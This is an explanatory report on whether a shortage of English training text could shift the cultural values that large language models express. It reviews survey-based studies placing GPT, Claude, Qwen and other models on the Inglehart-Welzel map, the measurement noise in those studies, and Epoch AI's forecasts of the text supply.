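# Data exhaustion and the cultural values of frontier AI models

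## How could a shortage of English text change a model's values?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, in which English usually has the largest share. Some forecasters expect developers to reach data exhaustion, the point at which training runs have used all the good, publicly available text written by humans. A developer who ran out of such text in English could turn to social media posts in other languages, which are plentiful. The people who write those posts do not always share the outlook of people who write in English, on family and religion for instance, so training on them might change the values in a model's answers.

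The claim is conditional, and judging it takes some knowledge of how a model gets from training text to an answer and how researchers measure values in people.

### From training text to an answer

A young woman might ask a chatbot the same question once in English and once in Hindi: "My parents want me to become an engineer and I want to work in film. Should I obey them?"

Software first splits her question into tokens, the units of text a model reads. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the English version is roughly 25 tokens long. The Hindi version will probably need more, because developers usually fit the token vocabulary to text collections that contain little Hindi. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. The model converts each token into a list of numbers,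 updates those numbers layer by layer based on the tokens before it, and ends with a probability for every token that could follow. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Those probabilities come initially from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token in a passage of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The model is given no explicit instructions about parents at this stage, so whether its likely reply begins with the young person's own wishes or with what parents have sacrificed depends on which opening is more common after such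 questions in the collection.

This is why the data mixture (the share of each source and language in the training text) matters. Suppose one token in two hundred is Hindi. The model then learns from some Hindi discussions of careers and parents but from far more English ones, and the English discussions may influence its answer to the Hindi question a good deal.

A model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained is called a base model. It continues text, so it might follow the young woman's question with another question or a forum argument instead of advice. Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves, such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. If a developer's example answers all lay out the options and leave the choice to the user, they will push the model towards doing the same,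 perhaps in both languages. The model's advice therefore depends on one company's choices in post-training as well as on the pretraining text, which many people wrote.

A model's expressed values are the priorities shown in its answers, whether or not it holds them as a person does. If the model puts the young woman's own wishes first in ninety of a hundred answers to her question, it expresses a priority for personal autonomy. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found that chance and the wording of a prompt can change a model's survey answers considerably, so a single answer would be poor evidence.

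### Knowing, describing and defaulting

A model can know a culture's norms, describe them on request, and rely on them by default when it gives advice. Discussions of "cultural alignment" often conflate these, although a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Veselovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The model had the fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. The same could happen with the career question. If asked, a model might give a fair account of how a family in Lucknow would see the matter, but still give the young woman who writes in Hindi the advice it would give a student in Ohio.

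To measure the gap, the team gave seven models two-choice questions about names, cities and customs, in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. They compared accuracy on English questions that began with a line such as "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on the same questions in the local language without that line. In most cases, accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher with the explicit line, and the largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in a small model called Aya. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70-billion version. Putting one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the difference. So a user who mentions rupees may get different advice from one who does not.

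The team also showed that a model can contain cultural knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. They recorded Gemma 2's internal numbers on prompts with and without cultural context, averaged the difference, and added it back while the model answered prompts that named no country. The answers became more local. Naming the country in the prompt also made answers more local, but it made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. For example, a chatbot told that its user is Indian may write as if her family expects obedience.

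These models were from 2024, and most of the test items concerned facts. A more recent benchmark, *Location Not Found* (2026), also concerns facts. It examines implicit local and global biases in multilingual models, and treats alignment with subjective values and moral norms as a distinct capability. Getting the pumpkin right in Japanese does not show that a model has changed how it weighs parents against careers. The default is what matters for the claim about data exhaustion, because most people who ask for advice do not first explain their culture.

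### How researchers measure values in people

Measuring a change in a model's values requires human data for comparison, usually from the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. It has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries across seven waves, according to King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023). The latest wave closed in April 2024, when the organisers added interviews from India; the European Values Study's *New dataset versions* (2024) reports that the two surveys' joint file includes more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions.

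One item in the World Values Survey comes close to the young woman's question. Interviewers read out the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud" and ask how far the respondent agrees. In the sixth wave, 60.8% of respondents in India agreed strongly, compared with 22.2% in the United States, according to the survey's *WV6 Results By Country* (2018). The difference is real, but a large majority agreed in both countries, because another 55.1% of Americans agreed less strongly. The clearest difference is in how many disagreed, which was 21.9% of Americans but only 3.6% of Indians. Such figures also change over time. In the American interviews of 2017, 29.7% agreed strongly, by the unweighted counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry for the data.

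Researchers often compress many such items into the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), traditional societies stress ties between parents and children, deference to authority and absolute moral standards, and they reject divorce and abortion. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as a measure of how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, with self-expression at the freer end. By these accounts, the career question falls on both axes.

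The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the ten survey items that determine a country's position on the map. For the traditional axis, they are the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of the qualities people want children to learn, which sets obedience and religious faith against independence and determination. For the self-expression axis, they are happiness, signing petitions, homosexuality, trust in other people, and an index that weighs order and stable prices against free speech and a say in government. None of the items is about whether an adult should obey her parents about a job. A model could therefore move on the map because its answers about abortion changed, even if its career advice stayed the same, and the reverse is also possible.

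A second family of measures comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who worked at IBM and analysed some 117,000 questionnaires from its staff around the world. Two of his dimensions, individualism and power distance, are relevant to the example. Hofstede's *The 6-D model of national culture* defines individualism as the extent to which people feel independent, rather than interdependent members of larger wholes. It defines power distance as the extent to which the less powerful members of an institution, including a family, accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* reprints power distance scores of 77 for India and 40 for the United States. The original questions concerned bosses and working conditions, and the respondents all worked for one company half a century ago, so these scores are at best a rough guide to what a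 daughter in Delhi owes her father now.

This literature often uses the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for populations overrepresented in psychology. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier work in which models' answers to psychological questions most resembled those of WEIRD populations. These populations disagree considerably among themselves. In the seventh-wave data from King's College London, 32% of Americans named religious faith as an especially important quality for children to learn, compared with 5% of Swedes.

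### The claim in five steps

With these terms in place, the claim can stand as a chain:

1. English text runs short: developers use up the good public writing that people have produced in it.
2. Developers make up part of the shortfall with non-English text, and with social media posts in particular.
3. The added text carries different values from the text already in the mixture.
4. Pretraining absorbs those values, so that the base model's default answers change.
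5. Post-training leaves some of the change in place, and users meet it.

The claim depends on all five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. These odds are only an illustration, but they show why a strong result on one step, such as proof that Hindi posts favour obedience to parents, gives the conclusion only limited support.

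Some of these steps can happen without a shortage. A company that still has plenty of English text might add Hindi posts to its training data because it wants Indian customers, and its model's values could then shift through steps three to five. An experiment that showed such a shift would support the later steps, but it wouldn't show whether a shortage will ever trigger them.

In step three, the direction of any change may depend on which countries the non-English text comes from. The World Values Survey gives little support for a general rule that more non-English text means more traditional text. In China, 12.0% of respondents strongly agreed with the statement about making their parents proud, as did 4.7% in Japan. Both figures are well below that of the United States, although almost 30% of the Japanese respondents answered that they did not know. In the data from King's College London,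 21% of Americans called obedience an especially important quality in children, compared with 58% of Nigerians, 6% of Chinese and 3% of Japanese. If online posts resembled these national averages, which is a large assumption, text from Japan and text from Nigeria would pull a model's advice in opposite directions.

The fourth step depends on the difference between what a model knows and how it responds by default. A model trained on far more Hindi discussion of careers may get better at explaining what Indian parents expect but still give the young woman the same advice. More text would probably improve the model's knowledge, but the claim predicts a change in its default advice.

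One study gives some reason to doubt that the later steps follow automatically. Nguyen and Ahmad tested three models from the Chinese Qwen2.5 family, whose training text included a lot of Chinese, and all three gave answers on the self-expression side of the map. However, they asked every question in English through a chat interface. The result has several possible explanations: the Chinese text may not have carried very different values, post-training may have masked any difference, or questions in Chinese might have revealed values that English ones did not.

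### Language, country and culture

"Hindi", "India" and "Indian values" are different things, though the discussion so far has not clearly separated them, and neither does much of the research. A language is what someone writes in, and a developer can count how much of it is in a data mixture. A country is a political unit from which survey organisations draw their samples. Veselovsky and colleagues define culture as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a specific group of people, which neither a token count nor a border captures directly.

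Language, country and values can match poorly. In India, the World Values Survey needed ten languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, to survey 2,000 people in the winter of 2006–07. The Indian average on any item therefore mixes answers from people who could not read one another's posts. English, by contrast, is shared by many countries. It is an official language in Nigeria and the Philippines, where 77.7% and 67.1% of World Values Survey respondents, respectively, agreed strongly that making their parents proud was a main goal in life. A developer who added only English posts from Lagos and Manila might therefore bring more deference to parents into the training data than one who added posts in Chinese.

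Researchers know this but use the stand-ins anyway because they have nothing better. Veselovsky and colleagues call language a noisy proxy for culture but still treat the two as closely associated. Geert Hofstede considered countries only a convenient proxy for societies, and he found regional differences within some of them. Using stand-ins matters most when a study relies on two at once. A researcher might ask a model the career question in Hindi and compare its answers with the average for India, which includes Tamil and Bengali speakers and many people who never post anything online. Any difference could arise because the model doesn't match Hindi speakers or because Hindi speakers differ from the Indian average.

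## Whose values do current models express, and how far can surveys show it?

To tell whether a model's values have moved, researchers need to know where they started. Since 2023, they have looked for that starting point by giving models the questionnaires that survey organisations give to people. They largely agree on the direction in which models lean, but much less on how far any one model leans. This disagreement matters for the claim about data exhaustion because some extra Hindi or Arabic text in the training data might shift a model's values by less than the measurement error.

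### The early findings

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues released GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset from Anthropic, which develops Claude. It pairs questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global polls with the answers people in each country gave, so anyone can put the same questions to a model. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, summarizes their result as showing that models systematically underrepresent non-Western perspectives. Nguyen and Ahmad note that prompting a model to represent a specific country did not close the gap.

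In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave several GPT models a wider set of tests, covering personality and moral judgement as well as the World Values Survey. The models were outliers compared with people around the world. On cognitive tasks they most resembled people in WEIRD societies, and Atari and colleagues report that the resemblance fell steeply with distance from those populations (r = −0.70). That correlation is strong but leaves about half of the variation between populations unexplained.

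Tao, Viberg and colleagues first published *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* in 2023. A later version placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), on the Inglehart-Welzel map with 107 countries and territories. The models' answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. All five models are now outdated, but later researchers have copied the method, and its details affect what anyone can conclude from it.

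### From ten answers to a point on the map

Tao and colleagues began with 393,536 sets of answers to the map's ten survey items, from people in 112 countries. They standardised each answer by subtracting the item's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. This puts a four-point question about happiness and a ten-point question about God on the same scale.

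They then applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the ten answers along which people differ most, and then a second weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A further step, varimax rotation, turns the two axes so that each item counts mainly towards one of them. The two sums account for 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map leaves out well over half of what distinguishes one respondent from another. Finally, the team rescaled both sums to match the published map:

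- self-expression coordinate = 1.81 × first component + 0.38
- secular-rational coordinate = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores, first within each survey year and then across years.

To place a model, the team asked it the same ten questions, standardised its answers with the human averages and standard deviations, and applied the weights and rescaling used for the human answers. They put an instruction before each question, such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". For every model except GPT-3, they used ten versions of this instruction and averaged the results.

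An invented example shows how much one answer can matter. Suppose that people average 4 on the ten-point question about homosexuality, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the item has a weight of 0.3 in the first component. A model that answers 10 has a standardised score of 2, which adds 0.6 to the component and about 1.1 units to the model's position on the map. If new training text, or just a new wording of the prompt, changed the answer to 7, that contribution would halve and the model would move about half a unit towards the survival end.

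GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree. They varied on the secular-traditional axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were towards the secular end and GPT-4 Turbo was towards the traditional end. There was no trend over time on this axis.

It is unclear what these answers represent, because a model told that it is an average human being might give its usual answer or estimate what most people think. If GPT-4o was estimating, it did so badly, because its answers resembled those of Finns, who are not typical of people worldwide. Three of the ten questions also assume a life that a model does not have, asking how happy it is, whether it has signed a petition, and how proud it is of its nationality. Happiness and petitions both count towards self-expression,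 so a chatbot that post-training has made cheerful and public-spirited could score high on that axis whatever it answered about homosexuality or free speech.

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan then fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could describe Jordanian answers well but did not give them by default. Its average distance across all countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

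### Claude among ninety countries

Pourdavood, an independent researcher, asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, a much longer list of questions. The study used 55 of the 353 World Values Survey items in GlobalOpinionQA, all on subjects where countries disagree strongly, such as sexual morality, religion, military rule and income equality. Claude answered each question five times and was told to pick the option that best represented its view, so it answered as itself rather than as an average human being.

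Claude's answers correlated most closely with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Libya (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of all 90 national averages. When asked how justifiable sex before marriage is, it answered 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 8.83. On a ten-point question about income equality, it chose 2, while national averages ranged from 4.37 to 9.37.

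Pourdavood concludes that Claude occupies positions that no human population holds, which is true of national averages but would be misleading about individual people. An average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent chooses it. The highest national average for the justifiability of homosexuality was 9.02, so some respondents in that country must have answered 10, and probably a great many did. Claude's answer of 10 would be unremarkable from a person there. Pourdavood acknowledges this ceiling effect and that choosing divisive questions limits how far the result generalises. On the study's own version of the two map axes, the gap almost disappears. Claude scored 1.881 for self-expression and Denmark 1.869, while Claude's secular-rational score of 0.438 was close to Germany's 0.405.

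Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, but this adds only limited certainty because the wording was the same each time. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the wording for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On homosexuality, 25 of 29 alternative wordings produced a different answer than the original wording did.

The second half of the study is closer to how people use chatbots, because Pourdavood rewrote each survey question as a request for advice. The question about homosexuality became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay. The father's own parents wanted him to condemn it. Claude answered each request once with no location and once for each of twelve countries, with the line "I'm writing to you from [country]" added. Another instance of Claude then rated the position implied by each of the 715 replies. A human coder checked 40 of the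 ratings and agreed closely with them.

Naming a country had very little effect (0.108 standard deviations on average), and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. The rated position did not change in three quarters of the comparisons. When it did change, it moved towards the named country's survey answers 60% of the time. Most replies (61%) set out several views but leaned towards one, and only 3.5% left the matter to the user's own values or culture. On gender and family, 80% gave a plain recommendation. India was one of the twelve countries, so a young woman who told Claude she was writing from India might get a differently worded reply about her career but much the same advice.

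This does not contradict the result for GPT-4o and Jordan, because Tao and colleagues told the model to play a Jordanian, whereas Pourdavood told it where the user was. A model can imitate people from different countries well and still give users in those countries the same advice.

When Pourdavood also removed the instruction to answer as a survey respondent, refusals rose from 15% to 44% of replies, mostly on questions about religion and about which groups one would accept as neighbours. On the 33 questions Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the answers were nearly identical (correlation 0.98). The profile is therefore stable but incomplete, and the missing answers on religion leave the traditional axis less well measured than the other. Pourdavood suspects that much of the profile comes from Anthropic's constitution, the written principles the company uses in post-training,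 but could not separate its effect from that of the pretraining text.

### Twelve models and the noise in their answers

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the ten-item procedure in English in 2026, with twelve models and 88 countries. Ten of the models gave enough answers to be placed on the map. The table shows their positions under a neutral prompt and the number of unreliable items, judged by the noise-to-signal ratio explained below.

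| Model | Developer's base | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Items with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | United States | none | none | 4 of 8 |
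| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none | 4 of 9 |

All ten models are on the self-expression side. On the traditional-secular axis, four are on the traditional side and six on the secular side, and they are as much as 5.7 units apart. Tao and colleagues likewise saw that the GPT models shared a lean towards self-expression but not towards secular values.

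The coordinates are hard to compare with those of other studies. Nguyen and Ahmad standardised national averages, whereas Tao and colleagues standardised individual answers, which vary far more, so a unit on one map may not equal a unit on the other. Nguyen and Ahmad give (3.35, 0.50) as the earlier study's reference point, but they describe it once as the average of the GPT models and once as the position of GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of an exact replication. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a third method, splitting the ten indicators into thirteen components and weighting them equally.

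Pourdavood's scores put Claude Sonnet 4 level with Denmark, the most self-expressive country in that dataset, but in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less self-expressive than every other model except Gemma. Anthropic may have changed the model between the two versions. However, the two studies also used different questions and scales, and Claude was asked for its own view in one and to answer as an average human being in the other, so these results can't establish that its values drifted.

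To find out how reliable the positions are, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) / spread between models

Seed noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten runs in which only the random seed changes. Wording noise is the standard deviation over thirty versions of the prompt, which combine each of ten descriptions of the respondent with each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The spread between models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the same question.

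For Qwen2.5-7B on national pride, measured on a scale from 1 to 4, the seed noise was 0.48, the wording noise was 0.50 and the spread between models was 0.70. The ratio of combined noise to spread is (0.48 + 0.50) / 0.70, or 1.4. Asking the model this question once would show little about how it differs from the others, because a new seed or wording could change the answer as much as a new model would.

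The ratio exceeded 1 on 49 of 117 model-question pairs and 2 on 14, with a median of 0.87. Three further pairs had no ratio because of refusals. The questions about abortion and national priorities had the highest median ratios, and the question about qualities in children had the lowest. The most expensive models were not always the steadiest. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Claude's figures are lower limits, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the researchers recorded its seed noise as zero.

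The count of 49 failing pairs depends partly on the formula, which assumes the worst case by adding the two kinds of noise together. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total whenever both are present. For Qwen2.5-7B and national pride, the total falls from 0.98 to 0.69 and the ratio from 1.4 to 0.99, just under the threshold. Fewer than 49 pairs would then fail.

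The denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer to a question, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio would be high, even though the answers would make the models' lean clear. A high ratio is therefore a reason to avoid ranking models against each other, but it is less informative about whether they differ from people in Jordan.

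The wording noise of 0.50 applies to a single use of a question, but researchers can average over many wordings. If thirty wordings behaved like independent draws, the error in the average would be only about 0.09, which is small enough to detect quite a small change in one model after new training. Averaging would not remove an error common to all thirty wordings, such as an effect of asking in English.

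The prompt's tone had a separate effect, moving Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad consider the larger shift comparable to the distances between countries on their map. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed the models towards the self-expressive and secular corner. A researcher who tested an old model with a friendly prompt and its successor with a neutral one might therefore report a shift towards traditional values that training had not caused.

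Small changes to a question's wording can be just as misleading. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly to avoid refusals by AceGPT, and the item had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When they used the survey's own phrase, "How important is God", the median fell to 0.95 and abortion became the least reliable item.

### When the answer format matters more than the country

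In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the differences between countries, which the noise-to-signal ratio does not do. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers was 0.114. They then put the same questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reversed the order of the answer options or required the models to reply with a number instead of the full text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114.

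A hiring task gave more mixed results. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into contrasting pairs, such as one individualist and one collectivist version. The five models then rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the scores a great deal for long-term orientation (an effect of 0.77) but hardly at all for power distance (0.015). Asking the models to act as a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager shifted the ratings for individualism by 0.29. If these results carried over to the question about engineering and film, a model's stance on deference to parents might be fairly steady, while its stance on independence might depend more on the role in the prompt.

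Khan and colleagues also revisited a well-known finding that GPT-4o values human lives in some countries more than in others. They reproduced a ranking of countries when the model had to choose between them. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and the ranking disappeared. The trust question in the Inglehart-Welzel map forces a similar choice, offering only "most people can be trusted" and "you need to be very careful".

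Khan and colleagues' results on role-play look worse than those of Tao and colleagues. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a given country, the average distance between a model and human respondents was about six times the distance between one country's people and another's. Optimised prompts reduced this to about twice. The difference in method could explain much of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question, whereas Tao and colleagues compared positions on a map, which combine ten answers into two numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-4o may have come within 0.36 units of Jordan while getting several Jordanian answers wrong.

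All five of these models are at least a year and a half old. Khan and colleagues do not dismiss such surveys, but they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results. Without registration, researchers have a lot of room to choose the prompt that gives the most striking answer.

### The questionnaire or the training text?

Nguyen and Ahmad go further, arguing that the Western lean comes at least as much from the survey instrument as from the training text. If they are right, changing the data mixture might do little to shift a model's position, and the claim about data exhaustion would be weaker.

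They present this as a correction to Tao and colleagues, who they say attributed the lean to training data. But Tao and colleagues were more cautious and named three possible causes: the English prompts, which are part of the survey instrument; skewed training data; and the values of US-based developers.

Noise in the answers cannot by itself explain the lean. Random noise would scatter models in both directions, but all ten landed on the same side. If each model had an even chance of landing on either side, that would happen about once in 500 tries. The models are not independent, since developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, but noise would still not push them in a common direction. The survey could do so only if it had a consistent bias. Possible sources of bias include the English wording, the questions about happiness and petitions, and the effect of tone.

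The three Qwen models give the argument some support, because they landed on the self-expression side despite the large amount of Chinese in their training text. But the two smaller ones are very far towards the secular end, which may fit a model with Chinese training text, since few Chinese respondents prize obedience in children. Qwen2.5-7B is also 4.6 units below Qwen2.5-3B on the secular axis, although both gave fairly steady answers. Neither random noise nor a large share of Chinese text explains so large a gap within one family.

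AceGPT was supposed to be the clearest counterexample because its developers trained it further on Arabic text. If training text determines values, this should have moved it towards Arab countries. However, it has no valid position because it did not answer the question about national pride under any of the thirty wordings. As an illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This put the model at roughly (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe but not near any in the Middle East.

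The answers that AceGPT did give are also unreliable. Its ratio for abortion was 5.56, the worst in the study, with a seed noise of 4.12 on a ten-point scale, meaning that its answers jumped between one end of the scale and the other. It gave a usable answer about God for only 4 of the 30 wordings. These results may show that a small Arabic-focused model handles an English questionnaire badly, but they are almost no evidence of whether Arabic text changed the model's values. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that even regional models lack cultural alignment, which is a better reason to doubt that local text is enough.

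The weakest point in the case is that all the questions were in English, as Nguyen and Ahmad partly concede in their limitations. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model, which supports the view that results depend on the survey instrument. This also undermines the inference from Qwen, because it rests on English questions alone.

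So the questionnaire clearly affects the size of the lean and may account for part of its direction. The comparison with training text remains unproven, because none of these studies changed the text while keeping the questionnaire fixed.

### What holds for newer models

Studies of other models, using other methods, have found the same general lean. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with the World and European Values Surveys and found the highest agreement for WEIRD countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of advice in ten countries, found a lean towards individualism on average. *More biases of AI models* (2026), on the site Why Evolution Is True, reports that The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models in mid-2026 and that most of them fell in the self-expression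 half of the map. This lean can reasonably be taken as the starting point for any drift.

There is no such agreement about where a particular model stands. *AI Worldviews*, a summary of The Economist's test results, reports that the developer's home country was a weak guide to a model's position. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost identical, while R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same Chinese company, were far apart. Models from one developer can evidently differ a great deal without any shortage of English text. If a future release gives more traditional answers than its predecessor, that alone will not show that new social media text caused the change, even if the survey and prompts were the same.

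## Is usable English text running out?

Most discussion of a coming data shortage goes back to Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts trends in AI. In 2022, its researchers predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised this forecast in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028.

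The start of that window has now arrived. Whether English is already short depends on what the 300 trillion tokens include.

### How Epoch AI counted the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the team used Google's index as a stand-in and estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages. In Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The central values give:

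250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion tokens, because the team ran simulations over the whole range of each input. The index, for example, could hold from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages. The 95% interval for the raw stock runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the raw stock for quality and repetition to estimate the effective stock. From earlier filtering experiments, they concluded that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. Because developers can train on the same text several times, the researchers also allowed repetition to multiply the stock by at most five. As a rough check, 20% of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and a threefold gain from repetition raises that to 300 trillion. The headline figure therefore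 corresponds to about 100 trillion unique tokens.

On the demand side, the largest training collections in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The team averaged this trend with a second projection based on computing power:

tokens needed = √(20/6 × training compute)

Training takes 6 operations per token for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers), and 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. At those rates, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock.

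In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) cite a 2025 estimate that frontier pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the formula, such a run needs about 41 trillion tokens. But developers often "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) write that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times. Because the text needed grows with the square root of the overtraining factor, this would raise 41 trillion tokens to 410 trillion. The same amount of computation could therefore use a tenth of the stock or all of it, depending on the overtraining factor, which companies with closed models seldom disclose.

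The forecast's history is another reason for caution. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models can be trained on some repeated text without much harm, which raised it another two to five times. These increases came mostly from changes in what counts as usable text rather than from growth of the web, and what counts may well change again.

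### How much of the stock is English?

The 300 trillion tokens cover all languages, and Villalobos and colleagues did not break them down by language. Mohri and colleagues provide a rough estimate of the English share. They ran a standard language filter over a random sample of Common Crawl text from before 2023, and the documents that passed the filter as English contained 28.2% of the tokens.

At that share, the effective stock of English would be about 85 trillion tokens, of which about 28 trillion would be unique. If collections kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the English stock would run out about a year and a half sooner than the full stock. A developer who trained only on English would then reach the limit between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

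This calculation is crude. Tokenizers usually split other languages into more pieces than English, so the English share is probably higher when measured in words. The quality adjustment is also uncertain here, because it is based partly on RefinedWeb, a collection filtered for English. It therefore doesn't show how much Hindi or Arabic text would be good enough.

In Epoch AI's forecast, data exhaustion comes after developers have used the good text in every language. A developer on that path would have used Hindi, Arabic and Chinese web pages before 2028, rather than turning to them afterwards. An earlier shortage, of English text alone, is the one that could push developers towards other languages.

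Websites can bring data exhaustion closer by asking AI crawlers to stay out. Many sites list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, documented a rapid spread of such restrictions among the sites behind widely used training collections. A newspaper that restricts AI crawlers can still appear in Google's index, so an estimate of the text supply based on that index would still count its text. But crawlers can ignore the file, and older archives may still hold text collected before the restriction. These restrictions probably matter most for new writing and for developers who choose to comply.

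### Reading the same text again

The cheapest response to a shortage is to go over the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repeated text is worth. They summarised the results in a formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that describes how quickly repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it at about 15 from its experiments. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect.

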